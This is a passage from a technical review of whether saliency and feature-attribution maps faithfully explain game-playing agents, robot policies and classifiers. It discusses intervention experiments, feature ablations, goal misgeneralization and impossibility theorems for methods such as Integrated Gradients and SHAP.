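where the drop is in the log-probability of the chosen action. The subtraction removes the part of the effect that any mask would have. On one set of routes the new method scored 31.98 and Grad-CAM 17.66, but on another the scores were 28.46 and 27.83. The paper's overall score combines this with how well the highlights match objects relevant to the instruction, which rewards a plausible map even if the policy ignored those objects.

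Similar maps at different stages could also be correct, because a policy may largely ignore the instruction. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the attention layers of robot policies focused on the parts of the image relevant to handling objects, yet the policies often ignored small changes in the instruction's meaning. When they blocked one policy's access to the text while it generated its movements, its success rate on one group of tasks went from 96.0% to 96.5%. Blocking the image reduced it to 4.0%. The text could still have influenced an earlier stage of the computation, but a map that highlights the correct object doesn't show that the robot chose it because of the instruction.

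Work on self-driving cars has started to test such dependencies directly. *CADET* (2026) looks for planners that rely on things like building facades. It combines the effect of altering each element of a scene with a physical estimate of whether that element should matter, such as the time to a collision. The estimate supplies a standard of relevance that attribution scores alone lack, but the combined result no longer describes only the planner. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) alters a pedestrian or the lighting and records the direction in which the planned route and speed change. The direction matters because a squared score would be the same whether the car braked for the pedestrian or accelerated.

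## Do explanations drawn from saliency maps survive experiments on the game?

Researchers who control a game's program can move an enemy or a wall, instead of altering pixels, and see how the agent responds. Atrey and colleagues used such experiments to test explanations drawn from saliency maps. They concluded that the maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without other evidence.

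### What researchers read into the maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about game-playing agents. These papers made 46 such claims, and in every one the researchers took bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40 of the claims (87%), they also inferred what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. They reported further experiments for only three of the 46.

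In two of the three cases, the experimenters changed the game. They put an extra pellet beside a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual path, and the agent ignored it. They inverted a triangle of spaceships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third case, they watched more games of Seaquest and confirmed that the agent mostly lost its submarine by running out of oxygen.

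The appendix lists all 46 claims, and 17 of them came from a single paper, so the 87% may reflect a few enthusiastic writers more than the field. But others had the same habit. Eight claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, and Maier and colleagues point out that Greydanus's group verified saliency only for the hint pixels it had planted.

Some of the claims are hard to test as worded. One is that a racing agent "celebrates" shortly before reaching its target. Another, which Atrey and colleagues call unfalsifiable, is that a Seaquest agent shot a diver because it "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Defining "misunderstood" could make the second claim testable. If the agent takes divers for enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should barely change its action probabilities.

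### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Atrey and colleagues propose a template for claims that an experiment could refute:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel through the wall, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball toward the tunnel. They reason that if the agent has learned to recognise tunnels in general, a tunnel should stay about equally salient wherever it is.

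Testing this requires changing the game without changing the concept in question. They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Change | Same | Mirroring the brick wall |
| Fat-hand | Change | Change | Changes unintentionally | Teleporting the player |

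Most saliency methods use distortions. A fat-hand intervention changes something else that matters along with its target. The same change can fall into different categories depending on the claim being tested. For example, sliding Breakout's wall sideways keeps the tunnel intact but changes its distance from the ball, which matters if the claim is about aiming.

Atrey and colleagues ran their experiments in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that let them set the position of every object. They trained agents with A2C and computed gradient maps, blur maps and object maps. To make an object map, they painted over one object with the background colour and measured how the network's output changed. An object's saliency was the average attribution score in a box around it.

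### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In the original frame, the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. The experimenters slid the brick wall left and right by various distances, and the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Since the paddle was also on the right, the agent might have been responding to a nearby tunnel. To test this, they moved the ball and paddle to the far left too, and also tried mirroring the whole arrangement. The original pattern did not reappear around the moved tunnel.

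Atrey and colleagues concluded that neither the tunnel's presence nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explained its saliency, and that location on the screen probably played a part. They presented the results as example maps and graphs, without a statistical test.

This result is good evidence against the idea that the patch was bright because the agent detected a tunnel. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went. An agent could send the ball through tunnels on both sides while using different cues for each.

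### Changing the points display in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player travels along a network of passages and avoids enemies. The points display was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible explanation was that the agent had learned a fixed route and used its points total to look up the next move. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the display in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
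- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and subtracting 1 to 20 points at every step

They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps. The agent earned less reward under all four changes, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the display stayed close to its original pattern. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency over time:

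| Change to the display | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated resets | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random numbers | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed number | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Countdown from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The main text says that only one of the object-map correlations, which range from 0.041 to 0.274, is statistically significant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Because successive steps of a game resemble one another, these p-values exaggerate the evidence. The correlations are weak in any case, with even the largest accounting for only about 8% of the variation.

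Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, but this doesn't count against the maps. If an agent's preference for left over right is 0.1 × (45 − points), it goes left at 40 points, where the preference is +0.5, and right at 50, where it is −0.5. The slope is −0.1 in both cases, so an accurate gradient map would look identical even though the agent does opposite things. An attribution score can therefore stay the same when an input changes and still correctly measure how strongly that input affects the output.

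The maps suggested that the agent's play depended on its points display, and the experiment supported this surprising finding. The lookup explanation also predicts the loss of reward, but the loss doesn't prove that explanation, since a display of 3,000 near the start of a game is unfamiliar and might disrupt the agent for other reasons. A sharper test would show the agent a total it normally reaches later on its route and check whether it makes the move that usually goes with that total.

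### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. If so, saliency should fall as distance grows, giving a negative correlation. Atrey and colleagues checked this over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player and farther away. These are the results for object maps:

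| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | p-value | Correlation after moving the enemy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | 0.26 | −0.001 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.35 | 0.039 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.0002 | −0.022 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.275 | less than 0.0001 | −0.028 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.13 | −0.063 | 0.47 |

Moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency. The paper also reports no correlation during ordinary play, but two of the five correlations are significant. Enemy 4's fits the hypothesis, while enemy 3's has the opposite sign and contradicts it. The figure for enemy 2 is probably a misprint, because a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a tiny p-value, while −0.030 would give the 0.35 in the table.

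The blur maps gave different results. According to the appendix, their correlations in ordinary play ranged from −0.19 to −0.32 and were highly significant for all five enemies, as the hypothesis predicts. After the experimenters moved the enemies, only enemy 1 still had a significant correlation, and it was weaker, at −0.126. So nearby enemies were brighter in these maps, as they appeared to be, but distance itself explained little of the effect. The cause may have been something else that accompanies closeness in ordinary play, such as the part of the board where enemies tend to approach.

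This supports the paper's warning better than the object maps do, because here a real pattern largely disappeared when the experimenters intervened. Two limitations weaken the null results, however. Judging by the correlations and p-values for object maps, there were only about 110 to 150 observations each for enemies 2 to 5, too few to exclude a weak effect. The experiment also did not record whether the agent avoided the enemies that the experimenters moved towards it.

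### A bad score or a bad story

When saliency fails to follow the tunnel, the attribution score may be unfaithful to the network, or the score may be accurate and the agent may never have learned what a tunnel is. The second possibility is quite realistic because the later layers of a convolutional network usually have separate weights for each position. An agent that mostly saw tunnels on one side during training could respond to a gap in those bricks and ignore a gap elsewhere.

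Atrey and colleagues assume that a learned concept should produce similar saliency wherever it appears. Their experiments test that assumption and the faithfulness of the maps together, so a failed test doesn't show whether the assumption is false or the maps are unfaithful.

Separate experiments could test the attribution scores. Suppose the tunnel has a saliency of 8 in its usual place and 2 after the wall moves. An experimenter would fill in the tunnel with bricks in both frames and measure the change in the logits with the same formula the map uses. If the change is about four times as large in the first frame, the map correctly shows that the agent depends less on the tunnel after the wall moves. If the changes are equal, the map has failed, at least as a guide to what happens when the tunnel is absent.

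To test whether the agent aims at the tunnel, the experimenter would let the game continue from both frames, with and without the tunnel, and record where the agent sends the ball. The explanation survives if the agent aims at the tunnel in both places and is false if it doesn't, regardless of how good the saliency map was.

In Pong, saliency maps supported a false explanation of how trained agents play. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would watch. They had also built agents that choose actions with a readable decision tree, and one tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The enemy paddle follows the ball, so their heights are more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the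 enemy paddle invisible but left it playing, the performance of ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play.

Delfosse and colleagues say that this calls the maps' faithfulness and granularity into question. The evidence for poor granularity is stronger. The maps had marked the enemy, which turned out to matter a great deal. The agent was probably using the enemy to locate the ball, though people had assumed it was watching an opponent. To test whether the ball also deserved its high score, the experimenters would have to change the ball, not just hide the enemy. Greydanus and colleagues had come close to the truth when they inferred from their maps that a Pong agent was overfitted to its particular opponent. Their inference was one of the untested claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey.

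A screen without an enemy is also unlike anything the agent saw in training, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the collapse. Another version of the game keeps the enemy visible but freezes it while the ball approaches the agent. This breaks the link between ball and enemy without removing either. *HackAtari* (2024), which collected 50 such variations, argues that importance maps can't detect the Pong shortcut and that altered games are necessary.

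In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended the collection to more than 224 variations of 33 games. They looked for changes that make a game easier, such as stopping all the traffic that a chicken has to cross. On 15 games, they compared deep agents with about 130 people who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes. People improved on 13 of the altered games. IMPALA, the deep agent that coped best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

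Blüml and colleagues take this as proof that the agents learned shortcuts. The human results rule out harder games as the explanation, but unfamiliar frames could again be part of the cause. The failures show that a reassuring map does not guarantee robust play. Identifying which shortcut an agent uses requires a more specific change to the game, such as freezing the Pong enemy.

### Editing the network to test an attribution

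In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) changed the agent rather than the game. They trained the agent on CoinRun, where a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far end of each randomly generated level. The agent has no memory and failed only about 1 level in 200.

They used Integrated Gradients to attribute the state value to activity in the third of the network's five convolutional layers rather than to pixels. They then grouped the layer's channels into a few features using non-negative matrix factorisation. After looking at frames that strongly activated each feature, they labelled one "buzzsaw obstacle" and another "enemy moving left".

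These labels make a testable prediction: an agent without the buzzsaw feature should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play normally. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the layer's activity a, and the edit removes the part of a that lies in that direction before the next layer receives it:

a′ = a − (a · v / ‖v‖²) v

If v is (1, 0) and the activity is (3, 2), the next layer receives (0, 2). Hilton and colleagues built this subtraction into the network's weights and ran each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause:

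| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit made buzzsaw collisions about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. The other edit mostly increased collisions with left-moving enemies. Collisions with right-moving enemies rose less, which makes sense because enemies can turn round. Such specific damage would be hard to explain if the features had nothing to do with these objects.

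As the last row shows, removing the feature raised buzzsaw failures only about 39% as much as hiding the buzzsaws did, so the network must have had other ways to detect them that did not appear in the attribution. Repeating the edit raised this figure to at most about 50% without harming other abilities.

The experiment supports the labels and shows that the agent uses the features, but it supports the size of any one attribution score less strongly. Some scores had an unexpected sign, with a buzzsaw counting for success at one position and against it at the next. Hilton and colleagues suspect this happens because some objects usually appear together. If the end of a level should raise the state value by 2%, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall beside it, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. It would also be useful to remove a feature with low attribution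 scores, as a control, and check that this does little harm.

Other results from Hilton and colleagues suggest why general concepts may be hard to find in agents trained on Breakout and Amidar. When they trained agents on only 100 fixed levels, the features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the agents completed just 62% to 64% of new levels. With 100,000 levels, the agents completed over 99% of new ones, and two researchers judged 70% to 96% of the agents' features interpretable, though these ratings were subjective and not fully blind. Still, an agent that plays a nearly identical game every time has little need to learn a concept that works at every position, so a strange-looking saliency map of it may be accurate.

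### Moving the coin and changing the instruction

Correctly labelling a feature doesn't establish the agent's goal. Coins usually counted in favour of success in the CoinRun maps, but that doesn't show that the agent was trying to reach them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested whether other CoinRun agents were pursuing the coin, after training them with it always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agents often missed it and ran to the end.

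The coin still had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one. A positive attribution score for the coin could therefore be right even though the explanation of the agents' goal was wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and remedied it by training agents with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level. Those agents then found coins anywhere in the level.

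Researchers can run a similar test on robot policies by changing the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) kept the scene fixed and asked for a different visible object. All the policies tested mostly kept picking up the object originally paired with the scene, even though their intermediate layers responded to the new words. An attribution score that measured only those responses would suggest that the robot was following the instruction. The paper's attention analysis, however, found that the instruction contributed only weakly to the actions, which matches the robots' behavior.

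Checking whether a map changes whenever the action does is less informative. Zhang and colleagues altered the texture, shape or patches of the background in 1,000 recorded robot episodes and correlated the change in their maps with the change in the predicted action. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72, far higher than those for Amidar's points display. But their maps are built from changes in predicted actions, and a faithful score may stay the same when the action changes, as with the agent that turns at 45 points. They also used recorded images, so the robot's altered action never affected what it saw next.

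When experimenters do let the task continue, the result depends on which behaviour they measure. Kim and Park, whose simulated robot could make up for a missing early input with a later one, also tracked the path of its arm. In 62.5% of the input pairs that seemed to overlap, the later input helped the robot still succeed at the task without bringing the arm back towards its original path. Measuring only success or only the path would have missed part of this result. Experimenters therefore have to name the outcome their claim is about before the experiment starts, as the last part of Atrey and colleagues' template requires.

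## Can networks that behave differently receive the same scores?

People often use attribution scores to predict what a network would do in a slightly different situation. If the ball has a high score for "left", a reader may expect the logit for "left" to rise when that input increases a little. The prediction is reliable only if networks that would respond differently also have different scores. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that Integrated Gradients, SHAP and similar methods can fail this requirement so badly that a reader does no better than guessing. Conversely, two agents can choose the same action in every frame and still have completely different attribution maps.

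### Two functions, one score

Take a network with a single input t, whose present value is 1, and a baseline of 0. One possible network computes f₁(t) = t. Another, f₂, rises at a slope of 2 until t = 0.75 and then falls at a slope of 2:

| t | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 (present input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Both functions output 1 more at the present input than at the baseline. Because each function has only one input, every complete method assigns it the whole difference, a score of 1. Yet raising the input to 1.1 raises f₁ by 0.1 and lowers f₂ by 0.2.

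The same construction works for any score s and any behaviour near the input. The function can follow any curve between t = 0.75 and t = 1.25, and a straight line can join the left end of that curve to the baseline. If the function's value is v at the present input, a baseline value of v − s gives a score of v − (v − s) = s. A score of −5 is therefore compatible with a function that rises, falls or stays flat at the present input.

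Networks with many inputs have the same problem. Suppose the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, which are linear as well as complete, then score each input by how much its own function's value has changed from the baseline. Replacing f₁ with f₂ as one term of the sum would not change any input's score.

### Reading a score as a hypothesis test

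Bilodeau and colleagues describe the reader's task as a hypothesis test. In this example, the two hypotheses are that a small increase in the input raises the output and that it lowers the output. The reader chooses between them by applying a rule to the scores, and the rule may involve chance. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers "raises" when that is true, and specificity is the probability that it answers "lowers" when that is true. Each is measured for the network in the class on which the rule does worst.

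A rule that sees only a score of 1 must treat f₁ and f₂ alike. If it answers "raises" with probability p, it is right about f₁ with probability p and right about f₂ with probability 1 − p. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the theorem's bound:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the worst case, a rule that correctly identifies 90% of the rises can correctly identify at most 10% of the falls. Tossing a biased coin and ignoring the map does equally well. A more sophisticated rule doesn't help, because no rule can distinguish between two networks whose scores are identical.

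The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible networks must include functions that behave the same way near the input but in many different ways farther away. Piecewise linear functions with a few bends are enough, and neural networks can easily produce them. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, because the construction adjusts the function between the two.

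As the second assumption suggests, changing the baseline partly solves the problem. With a baseline of 0.8 instead of 0, f₁ scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and f₂ scores 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the scores have the right signs. The reader could also keep the original baseline and compare the scores at t = 1 and t = 1.1. Both approaches work, but because of completeness, they amount to comparing the network's outputs at two nearby inputs, which anyone who can run the network can do without an attribution method.

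The result applies to the usual form of SHAP, which fills in missing inputs without regard to the values of the inputs present. It doesn't apply to the version that fills them in according to how the inputs vary together. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. At t = 1, the gradient is 1 for f₁ and −2 for f₂, so it distinguishes them.

### How well the scores predicted real networks

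A worst-case proof does not show how well the methods work on ordinary trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and tested the scores on two tasks. One was recourse, which means finding how to change a feature to get a better output, as a refused loan applicant might want to do. The other was identifying spurious features, which requires knowing whether the output responds to a given feature.

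SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed near chance. Simple gradients sometimes did better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The advantage on tabular data makes sense because both tasks concern changes near the current input. Gradients may have failed on images because of the sharp swings in slope that SmoothGrad was designed to average out.

These experiments show that the theorem's problem also arises outside functions invented for a proof. The scores may still measure contribution correctly, because the input that contributed most need not be the one where an increase would help most, as with the saver's two investments. Someone who wants to divide an output into contributions from each input can still use a complete method.

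### Asking the network directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the network on altered inputs and examining the outputs. They estimate that this takes about 20,000 evaluations in an example with ten features. That is far more than the 256 used for one of Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps, but it may still be practical for a small network.

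The cost depends on how rare an exception the user wants to catch. If a fraction q of the neighbourhood contradicts the claim, n randomly chosen queries all miss it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

About 300 queries give a 95% chance of finding an exception that covers 1% of the neighbourhood, and about 3,000 are needed for one that covers 0.1%. No finite number of queries can rule out an arbitrarily narrow dip unless the user also knows a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

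Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, used queries of this kind on a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. The model combines many decision trees, so it isn't a neural network, but SHAP treats it in the same way. They took 435 patients and seven features for which doctors know which direction is worse. They then moved one feature at a time to the next-worse value found in the data, kept everything else fixed, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. The table compares the results for five of the features with the rank correlation, across patients, between a feature's value and its SHAP score:

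| Feature made worse | Cases where predicted risk fell | Correlation of value and SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | −0.66 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | −0.85 |
| Age | 40.0% | 0.34 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 0.84 |
| Earlier recurrence rate | 7.6% | 0.78 |

The model had learned to associate more advanced cancer with lower risk, probably because sicker patients in the trial had received stronger treatment. Abbas and colleagues conclude that SHAP did not reveal this, which is true of the summary plot clinicians usually see, where neither stage nor carcinoma in situ reached the top ten. The negative correlations in the table show both reversals clearly, so anyone who plotted the signed scores against the features could have seen them.

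The queries showed that in about a fifth of cases, the predicted risk fell when the number of tumours went up, by as much as 11.9 percentage points. From the SHAP scores alone, a reader would probably have concluded that more tumours always meant more risk, because the scores for this feature rose with the number of tumours, as they should.

Direct queries, like the tests that erase pixels, can give the model unrealistic inputs. A patient with a worse tumour stage and every other measurement unchanged may be unlike any patient in the data, and the model's answer for that patient may not matter in practice. For images, changing a single pixel is easy but rarely interesting, so the user must first decide which changes are meaningful.

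### The same actions with different scores

An agent such as the one that plays Breakout turns its logits into probabilities with a softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g of the input to every logit changes none of the probabilities. With two actions and logits z₁ and z₂, the extra factor cancels:

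e^(z₁ + g) / (e^(z₁ + g) + e^(z₂ + g)) = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Suppose x₁ records how far left the ball is and x₂ is the brightness of the points display. An agent's logits for left and right are x₁ and −x₁, so only the ball matters. Now add g = 5x₂ − x₁ to both:

| | Logit for left | Logit for right | Probability of left at (1, 1) | Gradient of the logit for left |
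|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | x₁ | −x₁ | 0.88 | (1, 0) |
| Altered agent | 5x₂ | 5x₂ − 2x₁ | 0.88 | (0, 5) |

The two agents choose left with the same probability at every possible input, but the original agent's map highlights only the ball, and the altered agent's map highlights only the display. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and occlusion give the same scores here as the gradient.

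A deletion test could even confirm the misleading map if the experimenter records the logit for left. Removing the display from the altered agent's input lowers that logit by 5, while removing the ball leaves it unchanged. The map and the test are both accurate for the logit, but the logit alone doesn't determine the action. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise measuring the change in probability or accuracy, either alongside the change in the logit or instead of it.

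The problem disappears if the map is computed from the difference between two logits. The gradient of the logit for left minus the logit for right is (2, 0) for both agents. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) does this with a relative of Grad-CAM, so that each map shows why a classifier prefers one class to another. With many actions, the user has to choose which alternative to compare against, and a map of "left rather than right" may look quite different from a map of "left rather than staying put". Afifi's maps of the margin over the best alternative use the same idea.

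Adding the same amount to all of an agent's Q-values doesn't change which action it prefers, but the Q-values then no longer predict the agent's return, so training would correct them. Standard classifier training doesn't correct the same kind of shift in the logits, because its loss depends only on the probabilities, which the shift doesn't change.

*How to Probe* (2025) shows that the training loss can affect attribution maps in practice. The paper compares probes, which are small classifiers trained on the features of an existing network. Some are designed to have the same predictions and loss, yet their attribution maps are vastly different. The paper also tests binary cross-entropy, which is computed separately for each class's logit. Suppose the right class has a logit of 2 and the only wrong class has −2. Adding 3 to both leaves the softmax cross-entropy at 0.018 but raises the binary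 cross-entropy from 0.25 to 1.32, because the wrong class now has a positive logit. Training with binary cross-entropy therefore discourages such shifts.

### Moving the zero point of the input

A change in how a program stores its images can also alter the scores without affecting any decision. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant m to every image and adjusted the network to compensate. A unit in the first layer computes w · x + b, where b is a constant called the bias. If the input becomes x + m and the bias becomes b − w · m, the result is

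w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

so every later layer receives exactly what it did before. Kindermans and colleagues did this with a network that recognises MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version received pixels from 0 to 1 and the other received pixels from −1 to 0.

A function of two pixels is enough to show the effect on the scores. Let the output be 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a white pixel in the digit and x₂ is a black pixel in the background. Under the second encoding the network computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 3:

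| Pixel range | Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Integrated Gradients, black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| −1 to 0 | (0, −1) | 2 | (2, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |

With the second encoding, gradient times input moves the credit from the digit to the background. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero does the same, because zero means white in that encoding. The gradient doesn't change, and neither does Integrated Gradients when the baseline stays black. Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern on the real network too, and Guided Backpropagation maps were also unaffected.

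The constant m doesn't have to be the same for every pixel. To make gradient times input produce a chosen score sⱼ at pixel j of a particular image, one can solve (xⱼ + mⱼ) × slopeⱼ = sⱼ, which gives

mⱼ = sⱼ / slopeⱼ − xⱼ

wherever the slope isn't zero. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target picture for a digit. They also added a checkerboard to every image, and it appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for all the baselines they tried, including black.

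"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" calls the missing property input invariance and argues that reliable methods should have it. For Integrated Gradients, the problem comes from the baseline rather than the formula. If the experimenter adds m to both the image and the baseline, the difference between them stays the same and so do the scores, even when m is a checkerboard. Someone who explains an agent should therefore check what zero means after preprocessing. If the program subtracts the average frame from each frame, zero represents the average value at that pixel instead of black.

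Sarpong and Commey note that other researchers have altered networks or inputs to produce attribution maps of their choice while barely changing the predictions.

### Networks from different random starts

Similar networks can have different maps even when nobody has interfered with them. *Signal or noise?* started networks from different random weights and trained them on electrocardiograms. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52, and it was 0.57 for the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm. The paper relates this to the axiom of implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks with identical outputs. Networks that are all accurate can still have different outputs, so these may have relied on different parts of the signal. In that case the different maps would be correct, but a cardiologist couldn't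 use any one of them to learn which part of a heartbeat matters in general.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for features that carry nearly the same information. If features x₁ and x₂ are almost equal in all the data, a model that uses only x₁ makes almost the same predictions as one that uses only x₂. But a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second. A ranking that stays the same across such models can't be faithful to both unless it leaves the two features unordered. The authors checked the core proof by computer. The limit applies to a single ranking for many models, so it doesn't prevent an accurate explanation of one network.

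### Are trained networks better behaved?

The worst case in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem may be rare. If the outputs of most trained networks rose steadily from the baseline to the present input, a positive score would usually be a good sign that increasing the feature further would raise the output. The bladder cancer model offers some support for this, since the signed SHAP scores revealed its largest reversals. The near-chance results on Bilodeau and colleagues' trained networks are evidence against it, at least for the tasks they tried. Scores can also mislead when the output never reverses direction. Integrated Gradients gave each of the two redundant ball cues a score of 0.5, although a further small increase in either would have changed nothing.

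Srinivas and Fleuret asked why gradient maps of ordinary networks look so orderly if a shift in the logits could make them arbitrary. Their answer treats each logit as a measure of how typical a picture is of its class:

p(x, i) = e^(fᵢ(x)) / Z

Here fᵢ is the logit for class i, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under this reading, the gradient of the logit for "cat" shows how to make a picture more typical of cats. If training happens to bring these implied probabilities close to the real distribution of pictures, the gradients will have recognisable structure.

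They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks to match the distribution more or less closely. A closer match improved the gradient maps, and a looser one made them worse. The network with the closer match classified 72.20% of the test images correctly, compared with 78.01% for an ordinary network. This supports the idea that trained networks are far from arbitrary, but it is a weak defence of their maps, since a map could be orderly because the network has learned what cats look like, including features it doesn't need to tell a cat from a dog.

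Networks trained to withstand small disturbances often have gradients that look meaningful to people. Srinivas and Bordt (2023) offer a related explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They show that this happens when a network responds less to changes that make a picture unrealistic than to changes that lead to another realistic picture. Its gradients then point mostly towards realistic changes. They also identify a regime in which networks are too robust.

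### How simple a function has to be

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the network could be. They start with all the functions in some class that give the observed output at the input. They then keep only those that would also have received the same explanation, and compare the complexity of the two sets. Their measure, Rademacher complexity, is based on how well the functions in a set can match random labels:

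R(F) = average, over random points xᵢ and labels σᵢ, of the largest (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) that any f in F achieves

Each label σᵢ is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. An explanation is informative if the set of candidate functions that fit it has lower complexity than the full set of candidates. For a linear function, the output and gradient at one point determine the whole function, so only one candidate remains and the complexity drops to zero.

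For the class of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, the gradient isn't informative. Anyone can take a function that fits the random labels and bend it in a tiny region around the input until it has the required slope, without affecting its fit anywhere else. Even functions that stay very close to a straight line cause this problem. Take

f₃(t) = t − 0.01 · sin(1000(t − 1))

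This function never differs from t by more than 0.01, but its slope at t = 1 is 1 − 10 = −9. The negative slope suggests that increasing t would lower the output, but increasing t from 1 to 1.1 raises it by about 0.1. The gradient is therefore misleading for f₃, even though it distinguishes f₁ from f₂.

SHAP looks at a much larger part of the input space, but Günther and colleagues prove that it is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The positive results require simpler functions. SHAP becomes informative, given enough random points, if the trees have a limited depth. Gradients become informative if the slope can't exceed some limit and can't change too quickly. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance and is s at the present input, it must keep its sign for a distance of at least

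|s| / β

With s = 2 and β = 10, the output is guaranteed to keep rising for the next 0.2 units. For f₃, β is 10,000 and the guaranteed distance is only 0.0009.

Limiting the size of a function's slope isn't enough to make a gradient explanation informative. Günther and colleagues prove that, for functions with limited slopes, the explanation is informative if it also includes how far around the input the gradient stays nearly the same. This is a useful standard for developers, who can test or enforce smoothness, but most ReLU networks have sharp bends and don't meet it on their own.

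Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the function is simple or the explanation is stable. Their theorems do not support so strong a claim. A gradient of −9 is a fact about f₃, even if it is useless for predicting larger changes. Their definition of "informative" also counts any drop in complexity, however small, so an explanation that meets it may still tell the user very little.

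In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) respond by giving up the usual axioms, which they argue are too restrictive. They begin with functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, decide how to score those, and build up to ReLU networks. Different ways of scoring the simple functions lead to several existing methods. The user therefore still has to justify a choice, but the choice concerns functions simple enough to think about.

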